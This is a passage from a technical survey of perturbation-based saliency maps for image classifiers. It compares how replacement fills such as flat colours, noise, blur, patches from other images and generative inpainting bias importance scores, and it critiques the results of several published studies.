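In MONAI, a toolkit for medical images, the default box multiplies the pixels by a factor that is zero at the centre and rises smoothly towards the edges. Users can instead choose a constant, the mean of the image or the mean of the patch. The resulting map stores the probability that remains with the box in place, so it is easy to misread: low values mark the important regions.

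MathWorks' MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity* replaces hidden regions with the mean of each colour channel in the input. *Perform occlusion sensitivity with Tensorflow 2.0*, a short example by Meudec (2019), uses mid-grey (127.5 on the scale from 0 to 255).

| Software | Default replacement | Colour that results |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Zero | Depends on the preprocessing |
| DEEL's Xplique | Zero | Depends on the preprocessing |
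| MindSpore | Zero, with no setting to change it | Depends on the preprocessing |
| MONAI | A smooth fade to zero | Depends on the preprocessing at the centre; close to the original at the edges |
| MathWorks | Mean of each channel of the input | The average colour of the image |
| Meudec's example | 127.5 | Mid-grey |

A replacement value of zero can mean black, the dataset's average colour or, if the preprocessing rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1, mid-grey. The same line of Captum code can therefore produce maps that lean in different directions for two equally good networks.

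The libraries also differ in patch size. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, MathWorks' defaults give a patch 45 pixels wide and a stride of 22, while MindSpore uses non-overlapping squares 7 pixels wide and Xplique uses ones 3 pixels wide. Maps from two packages may differ because of the patch, the colour or both, so all of these settings should be reported with any published map.

### Dark boxes in radar images of floods

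Radar images of floods are good for testing the lean towards bright or dark regions, because open water usually sends little of the signal back to the satellite and looks dark. A black box on such an image resembles a small lake. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) compares five replacements on a network that detects flooded areas.

The network was a U-Net, which labelled each pixel as water or background. The images came from a collection of about 450 hand-labelled scenes, each 512 by 512 pixels, from eleven floods. To score a patch, Schlegel and Hänsch covered it and calculated the average fall in the probability of water across the pixels outside the patch that the network had originally labelled as water. A positive score therefore means that covering the patch lowered the network's average probability for water elsewhere in the image.

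The five replacements were:

- The channel minimum is the lowest value in each of the two radar channels, and so the darkest possible box.
- The class mean is the average value of background pixels, which makes the box look like smooth land.
- The local constant is a single random value drawn to match the pixels around the patch.
- Patch substitution pastes in a patch from another image.
- Pixel shuffling keeps the original pixels of the patch but puts them in random order.

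For the last three, they repeated the random draw several times and averaged the maps. The main comparison used patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each about 0.4% of the image. They also tried squares 8 and 128 pixels wide and irregular segments that follow the shapes in the image. Larger patches gave higher scores, but a large square over a narrow river also covered the banks, so its score reflected both.

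They sorted the images into five groups by the extent and shape of the water and by the importance scores under the class mean. To see whether the maps agreed, they plotted importance against distance from the shoreline for each group.

With the channel minimum, background scored higher than water in all five groups, and the scores for water often fell towards zero. As with the black beetle, the dark box leaves dark water nearly unchanged but replaces brighter land. The linear account can't fully explain the results, because it predicts higher scores for brighter land, and the scores over land were nearly constant within each image. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that the network reacts to the extreme value of the box itself, which fits this pattern better.

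When the box is filled with the class mean, it looks like land, so the lean should reverse. It did in the groups with little water, where most of the background scored near zero and the water stood out. But water supported the prediction in only two of the five groups and counted against it in the other three. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that covering rough, bright spots in the water may help the network, while covering clean, dark water removes evidence. This is possible, but part of the contrast between groups comes from using the importance scores to form the groups.

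The local constant and patch substitution gave maps much like those from the class mean. Most pixels in the collection are background, so a random value or patch usually looks like land, as the class mean does. The agreement of these three methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Pixel shuffling keeps the brightness of a patch but destroys its layout, and with this method the highest scores lay along the shorelines instead. In a group of images with wide rivers, water supported the prediction under the class mean but counted against it under shuffling, even though the network, images and patch size were the same.

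Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test on 44 images with little cloud. They replaced regions in order of claimed importance and tracked the Dice score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the predicted water overlaps the labelled water. They first filled the regions with Gaussian noise, but the network classified them as water whatever had been there before. So they instead replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value.

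| Replacement used to make the map | Regions with the highest importance | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | Background | Usually above 0.7 |
| Class mean, local constant and patch substitution | Water in two groups, background in three | About 0.6 to 0.7 in the groups where background ranked first |
| Pixel shuffling | Shorelines and small areas of water | Near 0.7 in the two groups with the most water, near 0.3 in the others |

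A good map puts the regions that the network relies on at the top of the ranking, so deleting regions in that order should produce an early drop in the score. With the channel minimum, the Dice score stayed near 0.8 until the deletion reached the water, then fell sharply. This happened after about 60% of the ranked regions were gone in the images with the most water, and after 85% to 95% in two groups with less water. With the class mean, in the two groups where water ranked first, the score fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of the ranked regions in one group and the first 10% in the other.

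These results are evidence against the channel minimum, but weaker evidence than they appear. Giving water the colour of land will almost certainly remove the water prediction there, so the test favours any map that ranks water first. The maps measure how a patch affects the prediction of water outside it, and a map could measure that correctly and still score badly. Schlegel and Hänsch are also wary of the low values for pixel shuffling. In a patch with a small pond, shuffling mixes water with land, so the pond may rank high only because shuffling destroyed its outline.

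The benchmark covers one network and one kind of image, and dark boxes won't resemble water in every photograph. But it shows that a patch covering less than half a percent of an image can change the sign of the result.

### Mean colours, pairs and averages

A mean colour is the most common alternative to black, but there are several means to choose from. The dataset's mean makes sense in a linear model, where a region's importance is then how much it moves the score away from an average image's score. A region of average colour still gets zero, so a grey box has the same problem with a grey animal in front of bright foliage as a black box has with the black beetle.

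By default, MathWorks fills the box with the image's own mean, which depends on how much space each object takes up. If the black beetle covers 10% of the photograph, the mean brightness is 0.9. A box of that colour gives the beetle an importance of 0.9 and the ground 0.1, although the classifier uses both equally. If the beetle covers 90%, the two values swap. This default therefore gives more importance to whatever has the rarer colour, which may often be the object, so the map can look convincing for a reason unrelated to the network.

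Filling a patch with its own mean avoids a strong contrast with the surroundings but removes only the detail inside the patch. The hierarchical method of Cooper and colleagues does this, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the scores of many altered images, does something similar by default with segments of the image. In the beetle photograph, a patch entirely on the beetle has a mean of 0 and one entirely on the ground has a mean of 1. Filling either patch with its mean leaves the image unchanged, so both regions get a saliency of zero. Only patches that cross the beetle's outline change the image.

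Another remedy is to average two maps, one made with a black box and one with a white box. In a linear model, this gives the same result as a mid-grey box, because the average of w(x − 0) and w(x − 1) is w(x − 0.5). Averaging the maps for any set of colours in such a model gives the same result as using one box in the average colour, so regions of that colour still get zero.

Averaging the results from black and white boxes can work better in a real network. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 when a region's brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6, like that of a grey elephant, and 0 otherwise. A grey box over the elephant leaves the score at 1, so the elephant's importance is 0. A black or white box lowers the score to 0, so the average importance over those two boxes is 1. Averaging therefore helps when the network responds to one particular colour, but helps little when its response rises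 or falls steadily with brightness.

It is also possible to ignore the signs and average the sizes of the two changes. For a region of uniform brightness x in a linear model, this gives

½ · (|W x| + |W (x − 1)|) = ½ · |W|

where W is again the sum of the region's weights. The brightness has dropped out, so no colour gets special treatment. But the result is now the same for every image with a uniform region in that place, which makes it a description of the model and no longer an explanation of one photograph. Some dependence on the region's colour is what makes a map specific to its image.

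Sturmfels and colleagues consider a related replacement that gives each pixel the permitted value furthest from its own. In the beetle photograph, the ground becomes black and the beetle white, so each gets an importance of 1. The two add up to 2 even though the original score is 1, because inverting both regions lowers the score to −1. They object that such a replacement contains a lot of information about the original image and so can't represent missing information. It looks like a crude photographic negative, in which the beetle's shape is still clear.

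Sturmfels and colleagues point out that, when averaging over more flat colours, there is no obvious way to choose which ones to include. Drawing the replacements at random from a distribution is more natural, but it still requires choosing the distribution. One option is to use whole training images as replacements and average the results. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that integrated gradients, when averaged this way, often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

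Sturmfels and colleagues compared several replacements on 1,000 images by removing the pixels each map ranked highest. Training images and random values did better than most, but a blurred replacement did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring. They did not name a best choice.

An average also keeps the side effects of every colour in it. In the radar images, averaging a black box with a land-coloured one would still include the network's reaction to a false lake. Each extra colour also requires another full set of runs, so a grid of 49 patches takes 147 runs with three colours. A researcher can use the same runs to show the three maps side by side. In the beetle photograph, the average would give 0.5 for both regions, while the separate maps would show that each region's score ranges from 0 to 1.

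## Noise, blur and patches from other images

A flat box adds one colour and a sharp outline to the image. Noise, blur and patches from other photographs look less like a solid object, but each adds something else the network can respond to.

### Noise in a linear model

To make a noise replacement, a researcher draws a random value for every hidden pixel, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a chosen mean μ and standard deviation s. This destroys both the detail and the colour of the region. In the linear model, where each pixel i has a weight w_i, covering a region S with noise gives an expected importance of

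E[f(x) − f(x′)] = Σ_{i in S} w_i (x_i − μ)

A flat box of colour μ gives exactly the same number, so noise around mid-grey has the same bias as a mid-grey box. The noise only adds variance, which is s² Σ w_i² for one measurement if the random values are independent. Averaging over K draws divides this variance by K.

Suppose the black beetle on white ground covers 100 pixels, each with a weight of −1/100. Replacing the beetle with noise that has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives it an average importance of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between single measurements. Averaging 25 draws reduces this scatter to 0.004. With more draws, the result moves closer to 0.5, the value the grey box gives.

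Pixel values have limits, so the mean that matters is the mean after clipping. Noise centred on black with a standard deviation of 0.2 has half its values below zero. If the software sets those to zero, the mean rises to 0.08, a very dark grey.

### The texture of noise

A real network also responds to the differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, an edge detector that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right and sets negative results to zero gives zero everywhere inside a flat box. On independent noise with standard deviation s, it gives s/√π on average, or 0.11 when s is 0.2. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 992 such pairs of neighbours, so the noise adds about 112 in total, while the outline of a flat mid-grey box on white ground adds 16. Averaging over more draws does not reduce this effect, because every draw contains about the same amount of false texture.

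In the radar images of floods, the network classified Gaussian noise as water whatever it covered. Other networks hardly react to noise. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer two simulated robot arms towards a target, then added Gaussian noise to the camera image. Networks for the Fetch arm still reached the target at least 97% of the time. For the Jaco arm, networks trained with the simulator's standard colours dropped from 99.5% to 64%, or to 48% if they also received the arm's joint positions. Jaco networks trained on randomly changing colours and textures lost less than 10 percentage points. The noise covered the whole image instead of one patch, and the two arms had different tasks, but the results suggest that no one can predict how strongly a network will react to noise.

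### Matching the noise to the image

Noise can at least have roughly the right colours for the photograph. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, compute it separately for each image:

noise = (standard Gaussian noise) · SD(x) + mean(x)

where SD(x) and mean(x) are the standard deviation and the mean of the image's pixel values. They use this because covering regions in the ordinary way moves the image far from the network's training data. By the linear result above, their noise behaves on average like a box of the image's mean colour, so it also gives more importance to whatever has the rarer colour.

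Noise that matches these two numbers still has a different arrangement of pixels from a photograph, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If the pixel values have standard deviation s and neighbouring pixels have correlation ρ, the difference between neighbours has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.32s for a photograph with a correlation of 0.95 and 1.41s for independent noise, so the matched noise is more than four times as rough as such a photograph.

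Gaussian noise may also fall outside the image's range of values. If a black beetle covers 10% of its photograph and the rest is white, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3 (with black as 0 and white as 1), so about 37% of the Gaussian values would be brighter than white. Histogram replacement avoids this by drawing each value from those in the image, in the same proportions. Here it would produce a scatter of pure black and pure white pixels, with neighbouring pixels still unrelated. The pixel shuffling in the radar study likewise keeps the values within a single patch but scrambles their positions.

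Formby and colleagues also trained their classifier on the masked images, so it could learn to treat the noise as hidden content. On ImageNet it classified 68.0% of masked images correctly, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary classifier on whole images, even though the masks showed only about half of each image on average. On CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, they removed the part of the training that rewards correct labels for masked images, and accuracy on those images fell from 67.2% to 61.3%. The training therefore accounts for some of the good performance. They compared different training objectives but not different fills, so it is unclear how much the matching itself contributed.

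### What a blur leaves behind

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Its width σ, measured in pixels, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The blur removes fine texture and sharp edges but keeps broad areas of colour.

After a Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ, stripes that repeat every P pixels keep exp(−2π²σ²/P²) of their contrast. The centre of a disc with radius r keeps 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²) of its contrast with the background. The table applies these formulas to a zebra whose stripes repeat every 20 pixels and a ripe tomato 100 pixels wide.

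| Width of the blur (σ) | Contrast left in the zebra's stripes | Contrast left at the centre of the tomato |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% |
| 40 | 0% | 54% |
| 80 | 0% | 18% |

Blurring with σ = 10 removes the zebra's stripes but leaves the tomato red. If the network recognises zebras by their stripes and tomatoes by their colour, the blur lowers the "zebra" score sharply but barely changes the "tomato" score, so the map makes the tomato look unimportant. Dabkowski and Gal warn of the same problem with photographs of seashores and mountains, which contain little fine detail for the blur to remove.

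A wider blur would eventually remove the tomato too. But as the width grows, the blurred copy approaches the image's mean colour, and the replacement becomes a flat box again. The width therefore determines which classes survive the blur, and a width that suits one class may fail for another.

The effect of hiding an object depends on its size as well as its colour. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues studied agents that play video games. They replaced the usual grey square with a round blurred spot that fades out towards its rim, using a blur width of 3 pixels on frames of 80 by 80. They describe its effect as adding uncertainty about position, so blurring the ball in Pong makes the agent less certain where the ball is. The disc formula suggests something closer to deletion, since a ball with a radius of one pixel keeps only 5% of its contrast.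 The centre of a disc with a radius of 10 pixels keeps more than 99%, so the same blur only softens the edges of large objects.

The maps made by Greydanus and colleagues showed that, as the ball approached, the Pong agent relied on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The blur should have nearly erased the ball, so the ball's low score can't be explained by the blur being too weak. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the ball's path was predictable enough for the agent not to need it in every frame. Another, simpler reason is that they blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory of earlier ones. The map therefore shows what the agent needed from one frame, which may be much less than what it needed from the whole game.

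### Blur, constant and noise compared

In their mask search, Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because it creates fewer sharp contrasts. A mask value between 0 and 1 mixes a constant colour or noise with the original pixel, but for blur it sets the width, from no blur up to σ = 10. A half-strength mask therefore applies a blur of σ = 5, which reduces the contrast of the zebra's stripes to 29% of the original.

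To check that their results did not depend on the blur, Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks into on-or-off regions and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using blur, noise and a constant colour in turn. The score fell quickly with all three. This is decent evidence that the regions matter to the network's output with fills other than blur, although covering most of the main object would probably lower the score whatever the fill. The test does not show that a search with noise or a constant colour would have found the same regions.

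Each fall in score was measured relative to the score of a fully blurred image. If a photograph scores 0.9 and its fully blurred copy scores 0.5, a mask that lowers the score to 0.5 counts as complete suppression. Any evidence that survives the blur, such as the red of a tomato, is therefore not measured.

Fong and Vedaldi also tried blur instead of grey in the ordinary sliding patch. They tested the maps on about 20,000 photographs from the COCO collection with the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on an object of the right class. Maps made with the standard grey patch hit the object 44.5% of the time, and those made with blur 45.4%. On a harder subset, with small objects and several classes in each photograph, the figures were 36.5% and 37.5%. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 27.9% on the full set.

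The gain is small and may not be due entirely to the blur. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* describes the standard patch as a hard-edged square 35 pixels wide and the blurred one as a circle of the same width with softened edges. They expected both the blur and the soft edges to help, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. A third condition, using a grey circle with soft edges, would have been useful. A map also scores well in the pointing game if it locates the object, even if the network recognised the class from something else in the photograph.

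### Patches from other images

A patch from another photograph has natural colours and natural texture, so it avoids the main faults of noise and blur. Because a single patch may contain anything, the usual approach is to average over many:

importance = f(x) − (1/K) · Σ_k f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x_k)

where x_1 to x_K are images drawn at random from a dataset. Each one fills the hidden region with its own pixels from the same position. The draws ignore the visible part of the photograph, which makes this a marginal replacement.

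In a linear model, averaging the scores over patches from many images gives the same result as filling the region once with the average of those patches. In a real network, the two results can be very different. For example, if the network recognises a grey elephant by its brightness, black and white patches each lower the score, but their average is a grey patch that leaves the score unchanged.

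One drawback of pasted patches is a visible seam. A piece of bright beach pasted into a dark forest has an outline as sharp as a white box's. Edge detectors respond to the seam whichever patch is drawn, so averaging over many draws does not cancel the effect, just as it does not cancel the texture of noise. Blending the patch into its surroundings softens the seam but leaves a strip where the two photographs overlap.

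The other drawback of patches is that they can contain objects of their own. Suppose covering a dog lowers the "dog" score from 0.9 to 0.1, but one patch in ten contains another dog and keeps the score at 0.9. The average score is then 0.18, and the dog's importance is 0.72 instead of 0.8. If a photograph of an empty lawn scores 0.1, the same patches raise its average score to 0.18. The lawn then gets an importance of −0.08, which wrongly implies that grass is evidence against a dog.

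An experiment by Formby and colleagues suggests how much content from another image can affect a classifier. They cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto ten other scenes, including a beach, a forest and a city. An ordinary classifier got 57.2% of these composites right, compared with 70.2% of the usual photographs, although the objects were unchanged. It labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion, apparently in response to the beach. The overall drop also includes the effects of the seams and of losing the original backgrounds, which the experiment can't separate from the effect of the new scenes.

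### The robot arms and the average frame

Dai and colleagues first made maps for their robot-arm agents using the blurred spot that Greydanus and colleagues had used. They found that some agents confused the blurred location with the target. They regard this as a fault of the mapping method and not necessarily of the agents.

The confusion is not very surprising, because a blurred spot is small, round and different from its surroundings, and some of these agents were easy to distract. When Dai and colleagues added a yellow ball to the scene, the success rate of one group of Jaco agents fell from 99.5% to 28%, even though the target was red.

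Such a mistake is especially harmful in this kind of map, which scores each position by the distance between the agent's outputs with and without the spot. That distance is never negative, so if an agent turns towards a false target on an empty part of the table, the map marks that part as important, just as it marks a place where the blur has hidden something useful.

Dai and colleagues then replaced the blur with an average frame. They averaged frames from many test runs pixel by pixel and filled each hidden circle, 5 pixels in radius, with the same region of the average frame. The target moves from run to run, so averaging leaves at most a faint trace of it in any one place. The new maps had fewer false marks, though the evidence is a visual comparison of examples. The method needs one network evaluation per position, compared with K for a set of K separate patches.

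An average frame works well here because the camera never moves. Averaging a set of holiday photographs would leave a brownish haze in the middle. But anything that stays in the same place in every frame also appears in the average, so covering it with the average changes almost nothing. A fixed part of the scene can therefore look unimportant even if the agent uses it to work out where it is.

Even with the better fill, the maps did not reliably predict behaviour. With a red cube next to the target, the success rates of two groups of Jaco agents both fell from 99.5% to about 26%, but the map showed a strong response to the cube for one group and hardly any for the other. Part of the mismatch may arise because each map shows the best agent in its group, while the success rates are averages over the whole group.

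### Mixing replacements at random

Every fill has its own side effects, so some methods switch between several. When Dabkowski and Gal trained their masking network, they filled the hidden region with a strong blur (σ = 10) half the time and with a random colour plus noise the other half. This kept the network from relying on a pattern that works with only one fill, and they report that the masks improved greatly.

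Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use a similar scheme to train Ra-NEM, a network that ranks all the pixels of an image in a single pass. During training, they keep a random number of the top-ranked pixels and fill the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or noise, chosen at random. They also trained versions with only one fill and tested each on 1,000 photographs. A version scores higher if the class probability rises quickly when pixels are restored from the highest-ranked down, and falls quickly when they are removed in the same order.

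| Fill during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Blur only | 0.450 |
| Zeros only | 0.464 |
| Noise only | 0.465 |
| All three at random | 0.468 |

The mixture came first, but only by 0.003. When Møller and colleagues repeated the training five times with identical settings for another classifier, the scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.602. That spread of 0.021 is larger than the gap between the best and worst fills in the table. This suggests that the choice of fill during training made little difference here, and that any benefit of mixing was too small to detect.

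Their blur was also milder than its stated standard deviation (σ) of 5 pixels suggests. The averaging window was only 11 pixels wide, which cut off the weights one standard deviation from the center on each side, so it acted more like a blur with σ = 3. A mild blur leaves much of the hidden content visible, which may be why training with the blur alone scored lowest.

Mixing fills cancels side effects that point in opposite directions. If a black fill raises a class score by 0.1 and a white one lowers it by 0.1, the average is unaffected. But mixing only reduces a fault that occurs in just one of the fills. If the tomato has an importance of 0 with a blur and 0.6 with random colours, an equal mixture gives 0.3, half the value with random colours alone.

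Mixing fills also doesn't remove effects that all the fills share, such as a reaction to the outline of the hidden region. Fong and Vedaldi's mask with the swirls along the rim of a cup came from a search that used a constant colour, noise and a blur together, so the pattern worked despite the mixture. If a map records only the size of each change, as the maps for the game-playing and robot-arm agents do, even opposite effects add up instead of cancelling.

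## Filling the gap with a generative model

An inpainter fills a hidden region with content that fits the rest of the image. If the region covers a bird on a branch, a good inpainter continues the branch and leaves across the hole, without the outline of a grey box or the seam of a pasted patch. The altered image then looks more like the classifier's training photographs. But the saliency map then also depends on a second network, whose errors are hard to tell apart from the classifier's behaviour.

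The procedure is the same as for patches from other images, except that an inpainter generates the fill from the visible pixels and the mask. The classifier then scores the completed image. If the inpainter can produce different fills for the same hole, the researcher averages the scores over several of them. This is a conditional replacement because each fill depends on the visible pixels.

### Sampling from the neighbouring pixels

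The idea predates modern inpainters. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues built on a 2008 method for estimating a prediction when one input is unknown. The method averages the prediction over all the values the input could take, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Zintgraf and colleagues applied it to patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Modelling how those 100 pixels depend on the whole photograph was infeasible, so they used only the 96 pixels in a two-pixel-wide frame around the patch.

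They described the patch and its frame with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which records the mean of each pixel and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. With a single hidden pixel h and a single visible neighbour v, both with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a correlation of ρ between them, the hidden pixel has

mean = μ + ρ(v − μ)  and  standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

If μ is 0.5, s is 0.25, ρ is 0.95 and the neighbour's brightness is 0.9, the fill has a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A draw that ignores the neighbour would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so it would often put a dark pixel next to a bright one.

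Zintgraf and colleagues drew ten fills for each patch position and averaged the resulting class probabilities. They measured importance as a change in log-odds:

importance = log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(p′ / (1 − p′))

where p is the original probability and p′ the average after filling. On this scale a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 counts for slightly more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

They compared these Gaussian fills with patches from the same position in other images. For photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone, the Gaussian fills produced maps that were more concentrated around the object. The maps made with pasted patches also highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Part of this difference comes from the method itself, because with Gaussian fills a region can score highly only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours. They judged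 the maps by looking at examples.

Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, object that a Gaussian is a poor model of natural images and that a narrow frame leaves out the wider context. The model fills a patch inside a dog's face with fur-coloured pixels because the frame contains no evidence that an eye belongs there. Zhou and Kainz also consider ten samples too few, although Zintgraf and colleagues found no significant difference with more.

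The method is also slow. Zhou and Kainz count 501,760 altered images for one map and estimate 172 minutes of computing for VGG-16, a large network at the time. Their formula, which leaves out patches that extend past the edge, gives 462,250 images. To save time, they average inside the network instead of at its output, which is exact for linear layers and an approximation elsewhere. The approximation can fail when the network responds to one particular brightness, as in the earlier grey elephant example.

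### Autoencoders and GANs

Filling larger holes requires a model that has learned what photographs look like. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. If it is trained on images with holes, it also learns to fill them, usually with a rather smooth average of what could be there. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One fills holes, and the other tries to distinguish the results from real photographs, which pushes the first towards sharp, realistic texture. DeepFill, a GAN inpainter from 2018, fills the hole roughly and then adds texture from similar areas in the visible part of the image.

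Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used both kinds in a method called FIDO. Like Fong and Vedaldi's method, FIDO searches for a small region that determines the score. It gives each cell of a 56 by 56 grid a probability of staying visible. At each step it draws a batch of on-or-off masks from these probabilities, fills the holes, scores the images and adjusts the probabilities by gradient. The final probabilities are the saliency map. The masks have to be on or off because an inpainter requires each pixel to be either present or missing, which rules out half-blurred pixels.

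Chang and colleagues mostly used the preservation game, which looks for a small visible region that keeps the score high. The deletion game gave more artefacts, especially with a flat colour as the fill. They suspect this is because raising the score of any one of the 999 other classes is easier than raising the score of one particular class.

They compared six fills on a ResNet classifier, using the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and two measures. For the first, they drew the smallest box around the important part of the map and counted an error if it overlapped too little with a box that people had drawn around the object. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and it had to exceed one half. The second measure, the saliency metric of Dabkowski and Gal, crops the photograph to the map's box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier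 on it:

saliency metric = log(area of the crop) − log(probability of the class)

The area is a share of the image, with a minimum of 0.05. Lower scores are better, and a small crop that the classifier still recognises scores low.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur (σ = 10) | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour with noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
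| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN (DeepFill) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN scored best by far on the saliency metric but had the worst localisation error. Its error was only slightly lower than the 59.7% for a box around the entire image. In a test on 1,971 images, the GAN's maps had the smallest share outside the object's box of the six methods.

These results are consistent if the GAN's maps mark only very small areas. A few marked pixels on a goose's head all lie inside the box around the goose, but a box around those pixels is much too small to match the goose's box. The share of the map outside the box is a weak measure of quality, because a single dot anywhere on the object would get a perfect result.

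In the preservation game, the inpainter paints everything outside the chosen region, so it can help the classifier by rebuilding the object from a fragment. This may be why so few pixels are enough. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found signs of such rebuilding with the same GAN, DeepFill. When they kept only the bird in 50 photographs and had DeepFill paint the background, feathers and beaks appeared in the scenery. DeepFill's training had not prepared it to generate a background from an object. A FIDO map therefore shows which pixels are enough for the classifier and the inpainter together, which may be fewer than the classifier needs alone.

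Chang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from the fill. On 1,000 images, the older mask search with a blur scored 1.097 on the saliency metric, where lower is better. FIDO's search scored 0.763 with the same blur and −0.092 with the GAN, so the fill accounts for most of the improvement. But the GAN did not reliably help the older search, which scored anywhere from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold they used to turn its soft mask into a hole.

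### Superpixels and LIME

Agarwal and Nguyen put DeepFill into three existing methods, including the sliding patch and Fong and Vedaldi's mask search. The patch was 29 by 29 pixels, with a stride of 3. They used a revised form of the mask search, which starts from an empty mask and hides more pixels until the classifier's probability falls to chance.

The remaining one was LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which approximates the classifier near one image with a linear formula. LIME works with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar properties, so a red sign or a stretch of sky can form a single region with a natural outline. It proceeds as follows:

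1. Divide the image into superpixels, 50 in this experiment.
2. Make many altered copies of the image, typically 1,000, each with a random set of superpixels replaced.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Find the linear formula that best predicts the scores from the list of visible superpixels.

In its basic form, the last step is

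minimise Σ_i w_i · (y_i − b − Σ_j β_j z_ij)²

where y_i is the score of copy i, w_i is its weight, b is a constant and z_ij is 1 if superpixel j is visible in that copy and 0 if not. The coefficient β_j is the importance of superpixel j.

LIME hides many superpixels at once, so its copies can look very strange with a grey fill. In a photograph of a freight car, greying out superpixels in the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there. Across 100,000 greyed copies of 200 photographs, the classifier labelled about 20.5% as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-woods mushroom. When DeepFill replaced the grey, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. This is good evidence that the grey shapes directly affected the classifier.

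To test whether inpainting removes an object, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs and filled its outline in four ways. They then ran a second classifier on the filled images to see whether it could identify the species.

| Fill inside the bird's outline | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
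| Noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that inpainting removes the bird more effectively than blur or grey. The difference is large for blur and smaller for grey, where part of it could come from the bird-shaped outline that a grey fill leaves behind. Noise has the lowest figure, but it may confuse the classifier as well as hide the bird, so the low figure doesn't prove that noise removes the bird cleanly. The 8.9% that remain after inpainting could come from scenery that suggests a particular species, or from parts of birds that the inpainter painted back.

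The maps improved in a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. To compute the deletion score in the next table, a program sets pixels to zero, starting with those the map ranks as most important. The score is the average class probability during this process, so lower is better. A random map scores 0.208.

| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainting | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, inpainting |
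|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Revised mask search | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The deletion scores are more convincing than the localisation results, because the deletion test used zeros and so gave inpainting no obvious advantage. Inpainting improves localisation only modestly. For the revised mask search, the difference is about seven photographs out of 2,000, whereas revising the search while still using a blur had already cut the error from 29.35% to 24.4%. The sliding patch with inpainting does only slightly better than a box around the whole image, which has an error of 39.7%.

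Inpainting also made LIME's maps more repeatable. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times on each image with different random masks and compared the maps with a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. With 150 superpixels and only 500 copies per run, inpainting raised the index from 0.163 to 0.371. LIME with a grey fill was more repeatable on some images, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects. For the sliding patch, they compared maps from five patch sizes. Inpainting raised the similarity index from 0.698 to 0.781 but lowered the agreement between pixel rankings from 0.404 to 0.317.

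### Healthy tissue in mammograms

In medical images, a careless fill can look like disease. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, studied a network that classifies mammograms as healthy or containing a mass. They trained their inpainter only on the 2,000 healthy scans in their training set, so it should replace a mass with healthy tissue.

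Major and colleagues used an inpainter with partial convolutions. Each filter uses only the visible pixels beneath it and rescales its result according to how many there are. A position with at least one visible pixel under the filter counts as filled in the next layer, so the hole closes from its edge inwards. They then searched for a small, smooth region that, when inpainted, makes the classifier classify the scan as healthy.

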